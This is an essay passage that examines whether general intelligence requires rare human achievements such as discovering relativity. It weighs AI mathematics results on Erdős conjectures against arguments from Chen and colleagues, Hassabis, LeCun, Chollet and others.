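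GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, but at a cost of $405, so the result did not count. (It was able to overspend because its prices, not yet public at the time, turned out to be about twice what the test had assumed.)

The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the set-up. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at least once. The table covers every conjecture it attempted more than once.

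| Problem | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) emphasises that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

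Astra's chance of success varied from one problem to another. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table (about 7 per cent). If every attempt had had that chance, the probability of solving problem 74 six times out of six, as Astra did, would have been about one in seven million. Fifty attempts at each problem would therefore solve far fewer problems than the formula predicts for a uniform 7 per cent chance.

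Astra made only about three attempts at each of the 56 unsolved problems, so its failures are not conclusive. If it had a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all three times about half the time. Some failures may also have occurred because the proofs had to be written in Lean. Epoch AI notes that an AI's 18-page paper solving another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

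According to Epoch AI's benchmark page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one group of results for every eleven problems, although some of the results are only partial progress.

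OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who considers such claims unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. He questions how many attempts and how much help the proofs required, which a correct proof does not show.

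The Erdős results also don't show that Astra is a better mathematician than people are. Bloom left out every problem that already had a solution, so humanity's score on the list was zero by design. A critic who considers only tasks that machines have failed makes the opposite selection.

### What one copy shows about another

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. People share no such set of numbers, so one copy's success is much stronger evidence of what other copies can do than one person's success is of what other people can do.

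Suppose one person in twenty can solve a certain puzzle and always does so, while a model solves it in one run out of twenty. Fifty random people and fifty runs each have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one success. A person who solved the puzzle can do it again, and most of the others still can't, whereas the model has a 5 per cent chance on every new run, even after a success.

A copy's success therefore shows that every copy has some chance of succeeding under the same conditions, but not that the chance is high. Astra's six successes in six attempts on problem 74 are strong evidence of a reliable ability, since a model with a true success rate of 54 per cent would match that record only about one time in forty. One success in three, as on problems 548 and 571, is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the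 six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, which suggests that the copies were not simply repeating one memorised proof.

A model's results can also vary between attempts because it usually chooses its words partly at random, and the prompt, tools and budget may affect them too. ProofCouncil, which used Astra as its base model, solved two more First Proof problems than Astra did alone. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 also came from different harnesses.

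Tao discussed this in a post about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where students work alone with pen and paper. He wrote that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a tool receives and how people report its results, even though it is tempting to treat capability as "a singular quantity".

Shared weights also make failures less informative about machines in general. If a model lacks some necessary knowledge, a thousand copies will all fail for the same reason, so a critic who tests them all has tested only one machine. Other models may do better or worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a commentator who reported that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had since proved one of Astra's ten results. The commentator inferred that at least some of the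 ten had been possible before Astra. If so, they had gone unproved partly because nobody had asked. But it may also have helped that people now knew which problems were worth trying.

### Intelligence as a collective achievement

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to using any individual person as the standard. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. In their view, even the most advanced ideas depend on a shared language, cooperation and learning that builds up over generations, and a group can outperform its best member. They therefore call the usual comparison between AI and human intelligence "a category error".

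The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers behind the term WEIRD, made a fuller case for the collective view in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes cumulative culture, in which people learn from earlier generations and add improvements, until a group has techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo without the preparation that local Aboriginal people used to make it safe. Burke and Wills died, and a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

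If the credit for relativity belongs to a culture, Einstein's success doesn't show what a human could do alone. A critic can't cite relativity as the achievement of an individual human and fault a single model for not matching it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger use the collective view to cast doubt on claims that AI will soon surpass human intelligence, but it weakens the argument from human success just as much, because if comparing machines with humans is a category error, the comparison can't show that machines are behind.

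Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also draw too simple a contrast between cooperative humans and AI systems, which they say process information in isolation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI used a large swarm of agents for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such agents may not form the social bonds that Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also consider important, but they can divide up work. A comparison that counts people's collaborators should therefore count the whole swarm.

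Human and machine achievements are hard to separate completely, because models learn from what people have written. Tao points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that mathematicians have built and rebuilt over centuries. A model's proof can still count as its own achievement, and not just that of human culture, as relativity counts as Einstein's even though he also built on earlier work.

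People and models inherit culture differently. A large model trains on far more text than anyone could read, while people also learn through touch, imitation and company. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a model inherits only a narrow part of human culture. Any individual, including Einstein, also inherits only a narrow part of it.

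One way to allow for this inheritance is to measure what a person or a model can add to it. The Erdős test measures this fairly well for models. Astra had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but none contained a complete solution to any of the 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution may still be mostly a new combination of known ideas, which is also true of many human proofs. A full comparison with people would require mathematicians to attempt the same problems with the same library and time limit.

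Sometimes a person and a model produce a result together. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. Two independent groups said they had full confidence in its 17 million lines of code, though the proof still faces scrutiny. If the proof is correct, it shows that Alpöge and Claude could find it together, but it doesn't show whether either could have found it alone.

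## Whether general intelligence requires what only a few people achieve

Even if some humans can do something that no machine can, a critic still needs premise (4), that general intelligence requires it. Whether that premise is true depends partly on what "general intelligence" means, which researchers have never agreed on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, critics largely accepted their account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence.

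### The *Nature* comment

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They point out that "a human" is ambiguous. If it means a top expert in every task, nobody qualifies, not even Marie Curie, who won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry but was not an expert in number theory. If it means someone competent at everything, even Einstein fails, since he couldn't speak Mandarin. Chen and colleagues conclude that a definition that excludes essentially all humans must describe something other than general intelligence, such as ideal expertise or collective intelligence.

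The argument is that if general intelligence requires X, everyone who has it can do X. Ordinary adults have general intelligence but can't do X, so general intelligence does not require X. The deduction is valid, and it works for anything that most adults could not do even with training, such as discovering relativity. To keep such a requirement, a critic must either deny that ordinary adults have general intelligence or apply the requirement to something other than individuals.

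In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The Turing-test level calls for basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level calls for gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level calls for revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think leading language models have reached the first two levels, and they do not require the third because few humans reach it. Most people could not reach the expert level either, so by the same reasoning it can only be extra evidence, not a requirement.

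The deduction does not apply to abilities that nearly everyone has. Chen and colleagues also don't require machines to control a body, and they call requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that their own definition is about what humans can do, and humans can control their bodies. Their example of Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but whose intelligence nobody doubted, is a better argument. One clearly intelligent person who lacks an ability is enough to show that intelligence does not require it, however common the ability is.

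*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters if people use "AGI" for an engineering goal. A company might define AGI as a machine that can replace every expert on its staff. A machine that can't do this is not AGI by that definition, but it might still have general intelligence, as each expert does without being able to replace all the others.

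### Replies to the comment

The published replies do not make genius a requirement for general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a letter to *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence has always meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say high scores on selected tasks do not establish such competence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among new photographs, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly.

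Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models gave confident answers. Recognising when you don't know enough to judge is a much better candidate for (4) than relativity, since most adults sometimes do it. People are often overconfident too, though, so the requirement would have to be modest. The study appeared in 2025 and may not describe later models.

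In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as black boxes and judging both by their outputs. He says we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas statistical prediction of the next token is already a sufficient explanation of what language models do. To show that a model is intelligent, someone would have to find behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

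But saying that a model "predicts the next token" describes what it does at each step and doesn't explain how it predicts well. To complete a new proof correctly, a model must somehow find the next line. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's test would also be hard for any mechanism to pass. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, we would presumably say that they had explained intelligence, not that people had none.

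The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger objection on Daily Nous. He imagined an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. Nobody could build it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin's point is that intelligence cannot be defined as good behaviour. He adds that language models show an unintelligent system need not be so large, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is disputed.

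Maudlin also defends treating people and machines differently. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if we know that someone has been making convincing imitations. When a stranger talks sensibly, we likewise rely on already knowing that she is human and that her brain works much like ours. If we begin 99 per cent sure that a stranger has general intelligence and only 1 per cent sure that a machine has, we need evidence 9,801 times as strong (99 × 99) to become as confident about the machine. So it isn't necessarily a bias to ask for more evidence about machines, but doing so doesn't change what general intelligence requires.

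### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would provide very strong evidence of general intelligence if a system passed it. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier version, in which he asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, or arrive at relativity with the information Einstein had. In February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed a more specific version of the relativity test, which would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI.

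As Hassabis states the test, passing it is sufficient for AGI. Passing can't be necessary for general intelligence, because every other physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and none of them found the theory before Einstein. Suppose a system with general intelligence has one chance in a million of passing and a system without it has one in a billion. A pass then favours general intelligence by 1,000 to 1, while a failure favours its absence by only about 1.000001 to 1.

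The test would also be hard to run fairly. A single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer, and so could a question that hinted at which facts mattered.

A training cut-off of 1911 gives the system a considerable start. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, follows Einstein's work year by year. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, while writing a review of relativity. In 1912 he realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. They came close to the right equations but rejected them by mistake, and Einstein did not find the final version until November 1915. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read about the 1907 idea, though it would still have to connect gravity with curvature. A 1906 cut-off would test much more of Einstein's originality.

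Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with those assumptions. He distinguishes abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising, from deduction, which draws out the consequences of premises, and induction, which finds patterns in data. He argues that induction would not have been enough for Einstein because Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

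This is a good argument against expecting general relativity from a program that only fits theories to observations. But Einstein started because of a conflict between theories, and Zahavy allows that a model might notice such a conflict in the scientific literature. He thinks the model would then fail to find the right assumptions because it lacks Einstein's ability to imagine physical situations. Some of his evidence is that models had difficulty working out the rules of arithmetic in 2024, which is a weak basis for calling them "structurally incapable" of finding those assumptions.

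### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, avoids the deduction's conclusion the other way, by denying that people have general intelligence. In December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that there is no such thing. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his reason, that people are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave chess as an example of human weakness, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves.

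LeCun mentioned mathematical arguments for his view, and a simple counting argument shows what one might look like. A rule that takes 60 yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no must give an answer for each of the 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of facts, or about 10¹⁸. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to store all its answers. The human brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, far too few to store that many answers. People can therefore learn only a tiny fraction of these rules.

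Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but called brains "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors later argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that a definition centred on humans can't be called general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* quotes their estimate that the brain covers "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

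LeCun is right that nobody has universal intelligence, but Hassabis's distinction between universal and general intelligence is a good answer. Nearly all the rules in the counting argument are useless, and a person who can cook, argue and learn to drive is general compared with a calculator. Even if people did lack general intelligence, that would not help the argument from human success, because lacking it would not distinguish a machine from people.

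Hassabis also claimed too much when he wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are both approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). A home computer from the 1980s also approximates a Turing machine if we imagine it with unlimited memory, but it couldn't learn to cook, because being able to run a program doesn't make a machine able to find it. By this standard, today's AI models would be general too, although Hassabis thinks they are still far from AGI.

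### What a rare achievement reveals

Hassabis had a better reply to the chess example. He wrote that it is amazing that humans could invent chess in the first place, along with science and 747s, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This suggests the best argument for treating exceptional humans as evidence.

The argument from shared design implies that nearly all people have the same basic learning system, with differences only of degree. A few of them used that system to discover general relativity. Evolution had not prepared it for physics, so the discovery shows that it can solve problems far from the ones that shaped it. We may reasonably expect a general learning system to have this ability. On this version, (4) is a requirement on a type of system, so it doesn't exclude Einstein's neighbours, who have a system of the same type.

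To use this argument against machines, a critic would have to show that a given type of machine can't make such discoveries. A few failed runs can't show that when humanity has had billions of attempts. By the same reasoning, if Einstein's discovery shows what human brains can do, one original discovery by a language model shows what language models can do, even if most of them never make one.

One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* suggests comparing machines with a human who had the same resources. Machines have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and the contributor would expect a human with as much to do at least as well. By that standard, a machine that had read all of physics and discovered nothing would look unintelligent. Most people discover nothing either, but they haven't read all of physics.

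But originality may not come from reading everything. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, writes that he was always a straight-A student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He found it very hard to question what he had learned. His experience is a reason to doubt that machines that excel in exams will make great discoveries. It is also a reason not to require such discoveries for general intelligence, since nobody would say that Wolf lacks it.

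Another contributor to Leiter Reports thinks that peak human ability is a reasonable standard, and it is reasonable as an aim for AI companies. Hassabis seems to have something similar in mind when he says, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "And I mean all." If "all" includes the abilities of both Einstein and Mozart, his standard combines the abilities of different people, and neither Einstein nor Mozart would meet it.

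### Learning from little experience

A critic can appeal to common abilities instead of rare achievements. Nearly every child learns a language, and nearly every adult can pick up a new card game in an evening. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, based his definition of intelligence on this kind of learning. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalise.

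Chollet's reason, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), is that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. ARC Prize similarly describes a machine that could learn any skill a human can. That phrase is also ambiguous. If it includes every skill that at least one human has learned, the standard is again the composite human. If it means the skills that nearly anyone can learn, the deduction of Chen and colleagues gives no reason to reject that standard.

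Machines seem to do badly on this measure. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language.

Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but if both took up a new game, we would expect the faster learner to be ahead a month later. Suppose one learner needs 100 examples to master a task and another needs 10,000. If only 1,000 examples exist, the first can master it and the second can't. Learning efficiency matters most for new tasks, which general intelligence is supposed to include.

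It is less clear that (3) is still true on this version. A language model needs an enormous amount of text before it can do anything useful, but afterwards it may learn some new tasks quickly. In one run, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Chollet's definition would allow for what Astra had already learned, but it should also allow for what evolution has built into a child, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

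Machines have a clearer weakness in remembering what they learn. Hassabis says that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because it can search the internet but what it finds doesn't change the model. An employee who learns something on Monday usually still knows it on Friday. But it is doubtful that general intelligence strictly requires this ability. Henry Molaison lost almost all of it after his brain operation, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. Someone defending machine intelligence can say that a trained model is in much the same position. A critic can reply that Molaison's intelligence had developed over 27 years of ordinary learning, and that a model that never remembers its work will be less useful than an ordinary employee, however well it reasons.

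### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a reason to doubt that general intelligence could require success at any single task. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are very many of both, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Two equally sensible weightings may rank the same two systems in opposite orders, so they reject a single scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

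Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice nothing but an image-recognition program gives it an absurd label. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Critics have taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone and which nobody counts as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

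They apply the same caution to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that the models are good at anything else. By the same reasoning, passing the Einstein test would be less conclusive than Hassabis suggests, because a system might be brilliant at physics but very bad at other tasks, such as planning a wedding.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view still allows some comparisons. If one system does at least as well as another at every goal in every environment, and better at some, it ranks higher however those goals and environments are weighted. They say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Today's leading models and people can't be ranked this way, because each can do many things that the other can't. A critic who shows that a machine fails across a wide range of everyday tasks still has evidence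 that it is less general than people, but a single odd mistake or failure to discover a theory is not enough.

### Originality and the mathematics of 2026

Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything is the oldest version of (3) as applied to originality. Recent results in mathematics show that at least three claims need separate answers: that machines can't prove anything new, that they can't devise new methods, and that they can't ask new questions.

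Machines can prove new theorems. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős conjectures that were open when the test began, and a computer checked its proofs in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but mathematicians must still check that the statement matches the original problem. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need ordinary refereeing, which could take years for so many papers. How many new theorems the unreleased model proved is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't affect Astra's checked results.

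It is harder to say whether machines devise new methods. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before these results, dismissed earlier solutions to Erdős problems. Citing Terence Tao, they argued that the solutions came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. A contributor to Leiter Reports, who cited a January paper on several AI-assisted solutions, thought they fell between known and new techniques, but closer to the known. Later proofs may contain more new ideas, but Lean can't be used to check this because it verifies only that a proof is correct.

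Some critics say that language models can only interpolate, filling gaps between examples in their training data. One contributor to Leiter Reports who holds this view adds that most human work, including most science, is also interpolation. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply to complicated data. Suppose a new problem has 1,000 independent features, and each has a 99 per cent chance of falling within the range of the training examples. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Almost every new problem would then fall outside that range on at least one feature, so answering it would count as more than interpolation.

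Zahavy's distinction between deduction and abduction doesn't settle the matter either. Each line of a finished proof follows from earlier ones, but the rules of logic don't determine which line a mathematician should try. To disprove a conjecture, she may have to invent an object that nobody has described before. Some of Astra's results were disproofs, so its work may have required more invention than the word "deduction" suggests.

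The claim about new questions has held up best. Hassabis asks for systems that can invent their own hypotheses and not just prove existing ones. Erdős and other mathematicians had posed the questions in these tests, so answering them doesn't show whether a machine can pose its own. Mathematicians could test the claim by ranking new conjectures without knowing which came from a machine. But if machines did badly, the result would be hard to use in the argument from human success, because very few people have posed a conjecture that mathematicians wanted to work on.

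### Versions of the premise that survive

Chen and colleagues' deduction rules out any version of (4) that ordinary adults would fail. The table applies this deduction to the main candidates and adds the evidence about machines.

| What general intelligence might require | Would ordinary adults fail? | Do machines fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a theory like general relativity | Yes | No such discovery so far |
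| Expert skill in every field | Yes | Yes |
| Proving a new theorem | Most would | No |
| Posing an important new question | Most would | Not properly tested |
| Belonging to a type of system that can make great discoveries | No | Unknown |
| Learning new everyday skills from little experience | No | Sometimes |
| Coping reliably with a wide range of unfamiliar situations | No | Disputed |

The last two rows contain the most defensible versions of the requirement. Both concern a broad pattern of behaviour, so a machine could meet them while failing at many particular tasks, as people do. The requirement on types of system can also be defended, but a critic who relies on it is no longer assessing the intelligence of an individual person or model.
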